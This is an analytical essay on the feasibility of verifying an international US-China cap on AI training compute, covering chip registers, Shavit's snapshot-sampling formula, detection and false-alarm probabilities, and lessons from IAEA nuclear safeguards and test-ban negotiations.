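# Assumptions behind feasibility studies of verifying international limits on AI training

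## What would states have to verify, and who has studied it?

Verification is how one party to an international agreement checks whether another is keeping to it. The agreement considered here would limit the training of very powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models, and the parties would be rival states, in most discussions the United States and China. No such agreement exists. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to continue their talks on AI safety and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). In July 2026 over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies (those building the most capable models) called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. IFP, an American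 think tank, cites their appeal and recommends that the US government use its talks with China to prepare verification measures.

Whether rival states could check each other's AI training is partly an engineering question, which a small group of researchers has worked on since 2023. Most of their proposals start with the hardware.

### Training compute, AI chips and compute caps

Developers train a model by running very large amounts of data through a network of numerical parameters, called weights, and adjusting the weights slightly at each step. The total number of multiplications and additions this takes is the model's training compute, usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, put the training compute of the most powerful systems of 2024 at roughly 10^25 FLOP. A compute cap forbids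 training runs above a stated number of FLOP, or requires approval for them. It limits capability only indirectly, but nobody can yet reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and Shavit (2023) points out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that training compute has proved a usable indicator of what a model can do.

AI chips are specialised data-centre processors that perform many such operations at once and exchange data with one another at high speed. The usual reference chip is Nvidia's H100, which performs up to 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Researchers add up different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents. A single H100 at full speed would need about 32 years to perform 10^24 operations, and a thousand would need about twelve days. Real training runs reach perhaps half of the chips' theoretical speed, which doubles both times.

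Checking is conceivable because frontier training needs so much hardware. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a short brief for policymakers, points out that frontier training cannot be done without compute, and that the chips sit in large installations that outsiders can detect. Their capacity is measurable. Because chips are physical objects, a government can withhold or track them, whereas anyone with access to a dataset or an algorithm can copy it and pass it on without leaving a trace. Few companies make the chips, and a single Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, produces about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which compares eight proposals, notes that further up the supply chain only three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory that the chips need, and one Dutch company, ASML, builds the lithography machines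 that print the most advanced circuits.

A verifier can count a state's chips to estimate how much training the state could do. To learn what training it is actually doing, the verifier also needs some information about the code and data on those chips. Shavit observes that training runs intended for social benefit and for crime require the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. Code and data are also what companies and governments most want to keep secret.

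### What a treaty might forbid

A full draft text exists. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that argues for a halt to the development of AI far beyond human ability. Their draft of November 2025 sets these limits:

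- It prohibits any training run above 10^24 FLOP.
- It prohibits post-training above 10^23 FLOP. Post-training means further training of an existing model, fine-tuning included, and the draft puts all further training of models that predate the agreement in this class.
- Parties must report any run above 10^22 FLOP before it starts and supply the training code, the data and an estimate of the total compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the facility must both approve it in writing, and the developer may use only techniques from an agreed list.
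- Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no report or approval.

To support the ceilings, the draft would also require anyone holding more than 16 H100-equivalents in one place or one network to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect almost no private individuals. The drafters reason that a cluster this small is too slow to break the cap. At full speed, sixteen H100s would take two years to reach 10^24 operations, though only about ten weeks to reach the lower ceiling for post-training. Because modern chips can gain speed by using less precise numbers, the draft counts either the number of operations in the format used or the equivalent number in 16-bit format, whichever is higher.

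These ceilings are below current practice. Scher and colleagues estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. They defend the ceilings by citing the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required naval powers to scrap existing ships, and the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which set a simple numerical limit of 150 kilotons on underground nuclear tests. They describe their own ceilings as guesses that negotiators should revise.

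Other drafters have guessed higher. In Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, one other draft prohibits training above 10^25 FLOP and two prohibit it above 10^27, a thousand times the MIRI figure. Those two also limit computing speed, to 10^19 and 10^20 operations per second, or roughly 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. The other four works in the comparison are verification studies that do not specify a ceiling. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, models a cap that the parties raise in steps once they have met agreed conditions. Finke adds that a cap alone would not pause AI development, because better data and algorithms would keep improving models under the same limit.

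A treaty could also contain very different rules. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, give examples such as regular testing of frontier models for risks to international security, public disclosure of every frontier model and its training compute, a halt to developing any model whose risks are unmanageable, shared access to leading models, and limits on military specialisation. Shavit suggests that rules could be conditional. For instance, a state might agree not to train a model beyond a given test score if more than a given number of FLOP had been used for reinforcement learning on computer code. Baker and colleagues argue that most of the verification work is the same whichever rule the parties choose, because the verifier always has to establish which models, data and code a state has used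 on its chips. They treat deciding which rules would reduce the danger as a separate, unsolved problem.

### Declared and undeclared compute

Researchers in this field borrow two terms from computer security. The Prover is the state or company whose compliance is in question, and the Verifier is the state or body that checks it. The Prover first declares its data centres and what it ran in them. Baker and colleagues start from a framework that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses for nuclear material, and divide the Verifier's task in two. The Verifier must show that the declared uses of compute comply with the rules, and that there are no undeclared uses. Each half has two parts.

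Suppose the Prover declares a training run of 8 × 10^23 FLOP under the MIRI ceiling. The Verifier has to confirm that the declared data and code produced the model, since a Prover could present the records of a small run to hide a large one. It then has to confirm that the declared run meets the treaty's requirement. For a compute cap this is the easier step, because the model's design and the quantity of training data determine the number of operations. A rule about dangerous capabilities would require testing the model itself.

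For undeclared uses, the Verifier must first account for the time of all the chips in known data centres, including any that the Prover describes as idle or busy with other work. Baker and colleagues call this compute accounting. If the ceiling is low, even a short gap in the records matters. A data centre with 10,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in two or three days at realistic speeds, so a gap of that length would be enough to hide one. The Verifier must also establish that the Prover has no secret data centres and no large collection of chips scattered over many small sites.

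Strength in one of the four parts does not make up for weakness in another, because a Prover intent on cheating would choose the part with the lowest chance of detection. The overall chance of catching a violation would therefore be the chance for that part. Baker and colleagues add the qualification that a Prover might combine small violations of several kinds.

Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification slightly differently, into three tasks. The first is to stop monitored facilities from breaking the rules, which covers everything Baker and colleagues ask about known data centres. They split the search for hidden capacity into the other two tasks, tracking new chips as factories produce them and finding the chips that owners already have. If the tracking worked perfectly, the search for existing chips would be needed only once, when the agreement began. They find that the eight proposals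 they compare concentrate on monitored facilities and give less attention to the other two tasks.

### The studies

The first detailed design came from Shavit, then at Harvard, and has three components. The first is firmware on each AI chip that, at random moments, saves a copy of the weights in the chip's memory and records a hash of it, a short code that works as a fingerprint. The second is a transcript of every training run, which the developer keeps, with its data, settings and intermediate results. Inspectors later collect the hashes from a random sample of chips and check that the training described in the transcripts would have produced them. The third component is monitoring of the chip supply chain, because a developer could otherwise train on chips that never enter the sample. Shavit calls this a high-level design and not a "shovel-ready solution". Hundreds of thousands of chips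 already sold in 2023 might lack the necessary security features. There was also no straightforward way to tell AI training from other heavy computing such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to remain exempt.

Wasil and colleagues survey a wider range of methods in less depth, sorting ten by the cooperation each requires. States could use five without the suspected country's consent: satellite and infrared imaging, whistleblowers, monitoring of energy use, customs data, and financial intelligence. Inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers need that country's permission. Automatic location tracking and automatic reporting of forbidden uses need cooperation from chip manufacturers. The paper also describes ways to evade detection, such as siting a data centre inside a power plant to disguise its electricity use, or pumping its heat into a large body of water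 to escape infrared cameras.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, published in November 2024 by two MIRI researchers, Scher and Thiergart (2024), examines how the American and Chinese governments would each verify that the other was following a bilateral agreement. Later work has mostly kept this framing. The paper covers three goals: locating AI chips, showing that known chips are not being used in a large training run, and confirming that safety test results belong to the right model. For the second goal, the Verifier would rule out facilities too weak to matter and then account for the chip-hours in the rest. Scher and Thiergart repeatedly argue that physical access can often substitute for technology that does not yet exist. For example, inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras at once, while chips able to prove their own location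 would first need better protection against tampering.

Two long reports followed in July 2025. Baker and colleagues drew on published research and 18 interviews with experts to identify more than twenty verification mechanisms, which they grouped into six largely independent layers. They consider only "large-scale" compute, meaning thousands of high-end chips working for several months. Two thousand H100s at half speed for two months would perform about 5 × 10^24 operations, so the smallest runs that the MIRI draft prohibits fall outside this definition. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, uses deliberately pessimistic assumptions to rate how verifiable five families of agreement are now and would be after five years of serious effort. Pooling resources for a shared project is rated "yes" at both points. Regulating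 computation in data centres, the family that includes a compute cap, goes from "no" to "yes", while regulating AI-enabled weapons goes only from "very limited" to "limited". One way to reach "yes" for data centres is to install purpose-built verification hardware in them and build another data centre, vetted by both sides, where computers could check confidential records without revealing them.

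*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November 2026, is the most recent of the main studies. It examines how the two countries could turn broad aims into concrete claims that can be checked, and discusses three complementary approaches, labelled oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. It also considers how the two sides could research verification methods that both would trust.

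| Study | Rule studied | Parties imagined | Conclusion and stated conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | Limits on large training runs: compute, data, methods or test scores | A government checking companies or another government; the Prover cheats only if it can still appear compliant | High confidence of detection, if researchers solve a set of open problems; small runs and some older chips escape |
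| Wasil and colleagues | Bans on unauthorised training runs and data centres | States, one of which is hiding a violation | No single method is foolproof, but several together could cover each other's gaps; some need more research |
| Scher and Thiergart | A ceiling on training compute; location of chips; authentic safety tests | The United States and China, with well-resourced attempts at evasion | "Likely feasible", even very soon, given strong political will and some participation by the monitored state; most methods need years of research |
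| Baker and colleagues | Any rule on the models, data and code in large-scale AI | States determined to conceal violations | States could eventually verify compliance, given significant progress on listed research problems |
| Harack and colleagues | Five families of agreement, including rules for data centres | States that also use AI for military and intelligence work | Rules for data centres are not verifiable today, but could be within a few years of serious effort |
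| Shih and colleagues | Shared safety commitments, restated as checkable claims | The United States and China | Methods vary in maturity; workable arrangements need more research, testing and contact with authorities and industry |

The field is small, and the same names recur. Aaron Scher is the first author of both MIRI publications and a co-author of the Oxford report. Miles Brundage contributed to the RAND and Oxford reports, and Peter Barnett contributed to the survey by Wasil and colleagues and the MIRI draft. The UN Scientific Advisory Board thanks Baker, Brundage, Harack, Scher and Robert Trager, another Oxford co-author, for joining the expert discussion behind its brief. Even so, the brief records sharp disagreement about verification hardware built to work between rival states. The most optimistic estimate it cites is that reaching production at scale would take two years and tens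 of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic experts consider it impossible.

Newer papers study questions related to the compute cap. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) covers bans on research, which the MIRI draft also includes, to stop better algorithms from making up for scarcer compute. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) uses a game-theoretic model to study how long a verified pause could last. In the model, cooperation holds as long as neither country loses more from the monitoring needed to deter a secret advance than it gains from cooperating. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheated would catch up with the frozen frontier sooner, and the other would have less time to respond. In Gan's worked example, the agreement can last until the nineteenth month.

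## How likely must detection be?

Shavit sets a target of a 90% chance of catching a forbidden training run within 30 days of its end. Shavit calls this the Verifier's desired probability and gives no reason for choosing 90% over 80% or 99%.

Most of the other studies describe the required likelihood of detection in words rather than numbers. Baker and colleagues ask what would let states "confidently verify" compliance, Harack and colleagues speak of "robust" verification, and Scher and Thiergart describe in qualitative terms how difficult it is to rule out large training runs. Koopmanschap and Barten consider monitoring of a known facility successful if it prevents violations "with high confidence". Wasil and colleagues come closest to a definition. They want warning signs that are "early and reliable", meaning that detection is very likely and comes before a state has gained any meaningful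 unauthorised advantage. Readers who agree on all the engineering could still disagree about whether a given system meets these descriptions.

Harack and colleagues deliberately do not specify how likely detection must be. They write that political actors will have to decide how much certainty an agreement needs and how much time, money and security risk they will accept to get it. They imagine a foolproof system that covers 80% of the Prover's hardware, and argue that the unseen 20% might or might not be acceptable, depending on the political reasons for the agreement. Whether it is acceptable also depends on how high the agreement sets the cap on training compute. If the Prover owned a million H100-equivalents, the unseen fifth, running at half speed, could perform 10^24 operations in about three hours but would need about four months to perform 10^27.

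According to the same report, no agreement in history has been perfectly verifiable. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty came fairly close, after years of negotiation over a narrow class of missiles.

### What it takes to deter cheating

One way to arrive at a target is to ask what chance of detection would make cheating a bad bet. Let G be what a state gains from a violation that nobody detects, and L what it loses if the other side catches it, both compared with keeping to the agreement. If the detection probability is p, cheating brings the state on average (1 − p)G − pL. This is negative, so that cheating does not pay, when

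p > G / (G + L).

If the gain equals the loss, detection must be more likely than 50%. That threshold rises to 90% if the gain is nine times the loss, and to 99% if it is 99 times the loss. Shavit's 90% chance of detection would therefore deter a state that stood to gain less than nine times what it stood to lose. Studying chips or sampling can't show whether this is true of real governments.

Heavier penalties also lower the required probability of detection. If the gain is nine times the loss, tripling the penalty lowers it from 90% to 75%. But the penalties are hard to know in advance. The IAEA uses safeguards, a system of inspections and accounting, to check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. In an early-1980s account of them, it wrote that detection might be no real risk to a state that expected no effective sanctions, and that states are very reluctant to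 specify beforehand what sanctions they would impose. It judged that collective sanctions against Italy in 1936 and Southern Rhodesia in 1968 had not been very effective. The AI studies add little about penalties. Wasil and colleagues leave responses to future work, and Koopmanschap and Barten set aside the institutions that would penalise violations. Without an estimate of L, nobody can say that a particular p is high enough.

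The inequality is also a simplification because it assumes that governments weigh average outcomes. A cautious government would need less deterring than this implies, and a reckless one would need more. Deterrence also depends on what the Prover believes p to be. The IAEA noted that it could raise the chance of detection by inspecting more intensively but could not know how a state perceived the risk.

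Suppose a government thinks the first country to reach some level of AI capability would dominate the others for good. The gain from cheating, G, is then far larger than any ordinary penalty, and the required probability of detection approaches 100%. The loss from being caught, L, may also shrink, because nobody may be able to punish a state that has already won. No monitoring system could meet such a standard. Daley (2026) reaches a related conclusion in *Proving the Negative* about a milder agreement, under which the United States and China would only declare and monitor their large training runs. Both might want the warning this gives if neither could be sure that a lead would last. If a large lead would be durable and decisive, the country in front would have no incentive to take part.

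The required probability of detection is lower under other beliefs about AI. A government that feared losing control of a very powerful model, the danger that motivates the MIRI draft, would see little gain in training one secretly, so a modest chance of detection might deter it. The required probability therefore depends on what each government expects advanced AI to do, which is disputed.

Verification is meant to provide assurance of compliance as well as to deter violations. The IAEA described the chief value of safeguards as evidence that a state is keeping its word, with deterrence as a subsidiary aim. If the Verifier initially thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the Prover is cheating, and a system with a 90% chance of detecting cheating and almost no false alarms finds nothing, that chance falls to about one in forty. Whether the Verifier can tolerate the remaining risk, or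 needs a higher probability of detection, depends on how much harm an undetected violation would do.

### Detection in time to respond

Detection is of little use if it comes too late for a response. A finished training run produces a file of weights, and Shavit points out that the owner could copy this file undetectably and run the model on consumer hardware. Since a large data centre can finish a run of 10^24 FLOP within days, a Verifier with a 30-day detection target might not discover the run until four weeks after it ended.

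Shavit describes a way to catch a run in progress, in which inspectors set their threshold at a fraction of the forbidden size and sample chips continually. Lowering the threshold greatly increases the number of inspectors needed. Shavit estimates that catching runs of 10^25 FLOP anywhere in the world would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year, assuming ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. If each inspector did 1,000 inspections a year, that would require 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. If the assumptions of Shavit's sampling formula hold, the workload is roughly inversely proportional to the size of the run, so looking for runs a tenth as large would take about 2,300 inspectors. By comparison, raising the detection probability from 90% to 99% would only double the original number. The smaller threshold also wouldn't help much against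 a two-day run, which could be over before inspectors examined any of its chips.

Harack and colleagues distinguish four moments: the Prover acts, it commits itself to a record of what it did, the Verifier checks the record, and the parties respond if necessary. Verifiers generally want short gaps between these moments. Provers may want long ones, because they worry less about losing secrets if compliance data stays locked away for a while. Technical limits can add delay, for instance if the parties check records only in a specialised facility. Harack and colleagues suggest that both sides might still choose quick checks because these make cooperation more stable. In Gan's model, the time available for a response also shrinks as a pause goes on.

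### False alarms

A Verifier can catch more violations by reacting to weaker evidence, but it will then accuse more innocent states. Nuclear accounting illustrates this trade-off. At a plant that handles uranium or plutonium as powder or liquid, inspectors compare the amount that should be there with the amount measured. The two rarely match exactly, because no instrument is exact. IAEA (2022), the current edition of the agency's safeguards glossary, explains that statisticians typically treat a difference as significant if it exceeds two or three standard deviations of the measurement error. With a threshold of two, an honest plant would set off an alarm about once in 22 inventories, and with a threshold of three, about once in 370. But if someone had removed an amount equal to three standard deviations, the higher threshold would catch it only 50% of the time, compared with 84% for the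 lower one.

A Verifier that compared a data centre's power use with its declared work would also have to decide how large a discrepancy to treat as suspicious, since failed chips, idle periods and measurement error would all produce discrepancies. Baker and colleagues list predicting the power use of a given AI workload as an unsolved research problem. Shavit's calculation has no term for false alarms because a stored fragment of weights from a forbidden run is supposed to prove a violation by itself.

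Repeated testing makes a false alarm more likely. With a monthly test and a 5% false alarm rate, an innocent state has a 46% chance of setting off at least one alarm in a year. At a 1% rate, the chance is 11%. If violations are rare, many alarms will be false. For example, if a violation occurs in 2% of months and the test detects 90% of violations, about one alarm in four would be real at a 5% false alarm rate, and about two in three at a 1% rate. False alarms also weaken deterrence, since a state that expects to be punished even when it complies has less reason to comply. If the gain from an undetected violation equals the loss from a detected one, and the other side punishes innocent behaviour 10% of the time, the detection probability needed to deter a violation rises from 50% to 55%.

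The IAEA investigates anomalies before accusing anyone. In the early 1980s it planned its samples for a false alarm rate below 5%, but the actual rate was far lower because inspectors followed up each anomaly. They found many every year, mostly caused by problems such as printing errors, faulty measurements and broken instruments, and resolved them all. However, follow-up takes time, and in a data centre it may require access to the code and data that the Prover most wants to protect. Daley argues that every additional measure of assurance may expose strategically valuable information. If the Prover refuses access, the Verifier has no proof of a forbidden run. Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could define refusal as a procedural violation, and note that nuclear inspectors may already presume the worst when a state does not cooperate.

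### How the nuclear agency set its targets

The IAEA's objective under the Non-Proliferation Treaty is the timely detection of the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material. To plan inspections, it has had to set numbers for the quantity, detection time, detection probability and false alarm probability. It wrote that these "cannot be deduced from physical or technical axioms", and policy has to enter into the choice.

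Nuclear safeguards can base their detection goals partly on physics. A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb: 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Conversion time is how long a state with everything else prepared would need to turn the material into bomb components. The International Atomic Energy Agency estimates seven to ten days for plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. It provisionally set its detection times to the same order of magnitude as these conversion times. A compute cap has no comparable physical basis, because nobody can say how many operations it takes to produce a dangerous model. Shavit makes a small judgment about which violations matter by guaranteeing detection only for runs at least twice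 the threshold, on the ground that models improve slowly with extra compute and missing a smaller excess may matter little.

In the early 1980s the IAEA aimed at a detection probability of 90–95%. Its current glossary lists three common verification levels, 20%, 50% and 90%, and gives a formula for the number of items to check:

n = N(1 − β^(1/D)),

where N is the number of items, β the accepted chance of missing a diversion, and D the number of items a state would have to falsify to obtain the quantity in question. Take a store of 1,000 containers with a kilogram of plutonium in each, so that a state would have to empty eight. Inspectors would check 28 containers for a 20% chance of picking at least one of the eight, 83 for a 50% chance and 251 for a 90% chance. Shavit's target coincides with the highest of these levels, but Shavit compares only the number of inspectors with the IAEA's and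 does not justify the 90% by nuclear practice.

The agency also adapted its goals to what operators and governments would tolerate. Detecting a loss of plutonium within seven to ten days by complete stocktaking alone would have required shutting plants down so often that they produced nothing. The agency settled on two to three weeks, and relied on partial inventories, cameras and seals. At a few plants handling low-enriched uranium, measurements were too imprecise to reveal the loss of one significant quantity, so the agency accepted a goal of up to five. It also considered that a state might take a little material from each of many plants. It thought this would not appeal to a state, and did not plan against it because doing so would have required "a politically unacceptable inspection regime". The 90–95% chance of detection applied only to material accounting. The agency had no method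 for calculating the overall chance of detection at a plant that also had cameras and seals.

NPEC (2025), an American non-proliferation centre, criticises these compromises and calls the significant quantities "overly generous". The official detection goal for plutonium metal is now one month, but the conversion time is seven to ten days, so NPEC concludes that timely detection is not possible. In *The Role of Timeliness in IAEA Safeguards* (1989), Jennekens, who worked at the agency, and Lovett reported a wide range of views on how much timeliness the system needed and whether to improve it before improving sensitivity. The target also depends partly on trust, since the agency may accept longer detection times in a state where it has concluded that there is no undeclared material, according to the definitions quoted in NPEC's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*.

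### Three inspections or seven

The United States and the Soviet Union argued openly over such a number around 1960, while negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to inspect suspicious sites on Soviet territory, but the Soviets feared espionage. According to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*, Moscow offered three inspections a year in August 1960, against an American suggestion of 20. It withdrew the offer in November 1961, saying that the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies". The Arms Control Association recounts that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, dropped his absolute opposition to inspections in December 1962 but would allow two or three at most. Washington came down to ten and then, in February 1963, to seven, but the talks stalled there.

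The deadlock was partly scientific. The American government believed the Soviets could conceal underground tests below five kilotons, and said it needed seven inspections a year to be sure there were none. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*, written at the time, argued that better seismology had made the American insistence on inspections look unwarranted. But the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records disagreement over how many inspections were necessary even within the Kennedy administration, whose officials had access to the same science. Daley describes both three and seven as political judgments about how much remaining uncertainty each government should accept.

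The United States and the Soviet Union never agreed on the number of on-site inspections, and they also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language. In July 1963, after twelve days of talks in Moscow, negotiators agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Leaving out underground tests removed the need for on-site inspections, as the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains. States that could not agree on how closely to inspect data centres could similarly set a higher cap on training and leave smaller runs, which are easier to hide, outside the treaty.

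## What does a calculated detection probability take for granted?

Shavit gives a formula for the number of chips that inspectors must examine each year to meet the 90% target, based on the size of a forbidden run and the number of chips a state owns. For large runs this number is small, less than 1% of the chips in the example below. This result depends on several conditions that the formula does not include.

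### From a snapshot to a violation

A large model has too many weights to fit in one chip's memory, so developers divide them among many chips. Each chip holds a slice of the weights, which changes with every training step. In Shavit's design, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) copies and hashes this slice at random times, and the Prover keeps the copies. The times have to be random because a Prover who knew the schedule could swap in harmless weights just before a copy was made. The chip can either store the hash in memory that only the firmware can write to, or sign the hash, send it to a server that the Verifier trusts, and wait for a receipt before resuming work.

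The Verifier then draws chips at random from a register of all the chips the Prover owns. An inspector visits the data centre, or the Prover removes the storage drives and ships the servers to a neutral site. The inspector checks each chip's serial number against the register, reads the hashes and looks for signs of physical tampering. Matching the serial number also confirms that the Prover has not secretly resold the chip.

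An inspector cannot learn anything about a training run from a hash alone. For each hash, the Prover must supply the slice of weights that produces it and a transcript of the run, which includes full copies of the weights saved during training. The Verifier re-runs short stretches of the training and compares the results with the saved copies. It does this in a trusted cluster, a small data centre that both sides accept as secure, so that it never sees the data or the weights. The Prover needs a transcript for every run, however small, that left a hash on a sampled chip, because the Verifier cannot tell the size of a run from a slice of its weights.

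If the transcript is genuine, it shows how much compute the run had used by the time of the snapshot, and a total above the limit proves a violation. A single chip can therefore be enough to expose a run that used thousands of chips.

### The sampling formula

Suppose each chip performs *a* operations per day. A run of *H* operations that lasts *T* days then needs at least *H*/(*aT*) chips. If the Prover owns *C* chips, the chance that a randomly drawn chip took part is at least *H*/(*aTC*).

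The chip must also have recorded a snapshot. Shavit assumes that a snapshot is equally likely at any moment, whatever came before. If a chip records f snapshots a day on average, its chance of recording at least one in a monitoring period of T_m days is 1 − e^(−f·T_m). The chance that one inspection exposes the run is therefore

q = (H / aTC) × (1 − e^(−f·T_m)).

Inspectors draw s chips in each monitoring period, which makes s × T/T_m inspections over the whole run. The chance that all of them miss is (1 − q) raised to that power. To detect the run with probability p or better, the Verifier needs

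s ≥ [log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)] × (T_m / T).

One row of Shavit's table uses these values:

- H = 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, the projected requirement of a language model with 280 billion weights.
- a = 8.64 × 10^19 operations a day, an H100 running at 10^15 operations per second.
- T = 365 days.
- C = 100,000 chips.
- f = 0.1, or one snapshot every ten days on average.
- T_m = 30 days.
- p = 0.9.

The run would occupy 314 chips for the year. A random inspection would have about a 0.3% chance (q) of exposing it, so inspectors would need to examine about 63 chips every 30 days, or 771 a year. (The table's caption gives T as 30 days, but its figures match year-long runs. A 30-day run would require 758 inspections a year.) For the same 100,000 chips, Shavit's table lists 24,300 inspections a year for a run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, which took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, and only 60 for a run of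 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP.

When the run uses a small share of the Prover's chips, the formula at Shavit's settings gives a yearly number of inspections of about 2.4 times the number of operations that all the Prover's chips could perform in a year, divided by H. Doubling the number of chips therefore doubles the number of inspections.

The number of inspections changes proportionally less than the frequency of snapshots. With one snapshot per chip every hundred days, the 771 inspections rise to about 2,830, because many chips would have no snapshots to inspect. With one a day, they fall only to 732. Shavit wants snapshots to be as rare as the design permits, since each one briefly halts a chip and the chips training alongside it may have to wait.

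A Prover cannot gain much by changing the length of the run. A slow run uses fewer chips but gives inspectors more chances to pick one of them, and Shavit finds that slowing the run raises the Prover's chance of escaping detection by less than 5%. A fast run leaves evidence on more chips. Over 30 days, the run in the example would leave incriminating snapshots on about 3,600 chips. Over two days, it would need 57,000 chips, and about 10,400 of them (18%) would record a snapshot. Runs this fast are realistic. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, the largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of about 1.475 million H100s. At half its peak speed, it could perform 10^26 operations in about a day and a half.

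The guarantee starts only at twice the limit because the formula assumes that a run continues for at least H operations after the first H. Only snapshots from this later part are incriminating. A snapshot from the first H operations doesn't prove a violation, because the Prover could have stopped the run before reaching the limit. With the same inspections, a run of one and a half times the limit would have roughly a 68% chance of detection, and a run 10% over the limit roughly 20%. Shavit proposes halving H, which lowers the guarantee to the intended limit but doubles the number of inspections.

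### The calculation with current chip numbers

Shavit's worldwide estimate of 232 inspectors is based on a stock of 30 million H100-equivalent chips, which Shavit expected would take several more years to produce.

The world has probably passed it already. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had taken 660,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, roughly 3% of the global stock, which implies a total of about 22 million. Epoch AI separately estimated that 20 million had been sold by that date and, assuming chips take three months to install, that 16 million were in operation.

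The total for autumn 2026 has to be extrapolated. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported in November that compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. At that pace, 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 would have become about 40 million by the end of September 2026. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that in July 2026 more than 60 very large data centres had a combined capacity of about 12 million H100s, or 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. That implies a similar total of about 44 million, which may be too high because some of those sites were still under construction.

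The table below applies Shavit's formula to both totals, using the same snapshot rate, monitoring period and 90% target, and Shavit's allowance of 1,000 inspections per inspector a year.

| Limit (H) | Inspections a year, 22 million H100-equivalents | Inspectors | Inspections a year, 40 million H100-equivalents | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 17,000 | 17 | 31,000 | 31 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 168,000 | 168 | 306,000 | 306 |
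| 10^24 FLOP | 1.7 million | 1,700 | 3.1 million | 3,100 |

A limit of 10^26 would need very few inspectors, even after the recent growth in the number of chips. The MIRI draft's ceiling of 10^24 would need between six and eleven times as many inspectors as the IAEA had in 2021, and even then the guarantee would cover only runs of 2 × 10^24 or more. With only Shavit's 232 inspectors, the chance of catching a run of that size would be about 27% with the smaller stock of chips and 16% with the larger. These figures rely on Shavit's guess that each inspector could do 1,000 inspections a year, about four per working day. The inspector counts also leave out the staff who would check transcripts in the trusted clusters.

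Shavit assumes that chips train at full speed in 16-bit format. At the half speed typical of real runs, a violator would need twice as much chip time, so half as many inspections would be enough. But Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that major developers now widely use 8-bit numbers for training, and chips usually perform about twice as many operations per second in that format. The MIRI draft counts 8-bit operations in full, which would double the number of inspections needed and roughly cancel the first correction.

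Real stocks also mix old and new chips. A violator would pick the fastest because it would need fewer of them, so inspectors would have to sample chips in proportion to their speed. The number of inspections needed would then depend on total computing capacity rather than the number of chips.

The inspection work would keep growing under a fixed limit unless the agreement also slowed chip production. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. If the stock at the end of 2025 was split the same way, a limit of 10^24 would mean about 1.2 million inspections a year in the United States and 170,000 in China. Chinese inspectors would then need far more access to American data centres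 than American inspectors would need to Chinese ones, which both governments may find hard to accept.

### A complete register

The 90% is the chance that a random draw includes an incriminating chip. It equals the chance of catching the violation only if the register lists every chip, every listed chip keeps a true log, inspectors can recognise tampering, and the Verifier has a reliable test for false transcripts. Because the Verifier controls the random draw, a cheating Prover would instead try to make one of these conditions fail.

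Shavit proposes building the register by having an international group of governments monitor chip production lines. In 2023 fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make chips with features of 14 nanometres or less, the size that efficient AI training requires. Each silicon wafer, and later each chip cut from it, would be tracked from holder to holder, and the last holder of a missing item would be responsible for it. The register would list each chip's serial number and final owner. This could work well for new chips, but chips already sold have no such history. Inspectors who sample from the register can correct wrong entries, but their sample will never include a chip that isn't listed.

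Suppose there is a 30% chance that a violator uses only unregistered chips, and that nothing else would find those chips. Inspections can then detect a violation in only 70% of cases, so the overall chance of detection falls from 90% to 0.7 × 90% = 63%. Raising the sampling probability to 99% with more inspections would bring the total to only 69%. Deterrence falls more sharply than detection. At 90%, inspections would deter a state whose gain from cheating was less than nine times its loss if caught, but at 63% they would deter only a state whose gain was less than 1.7 times its loss.

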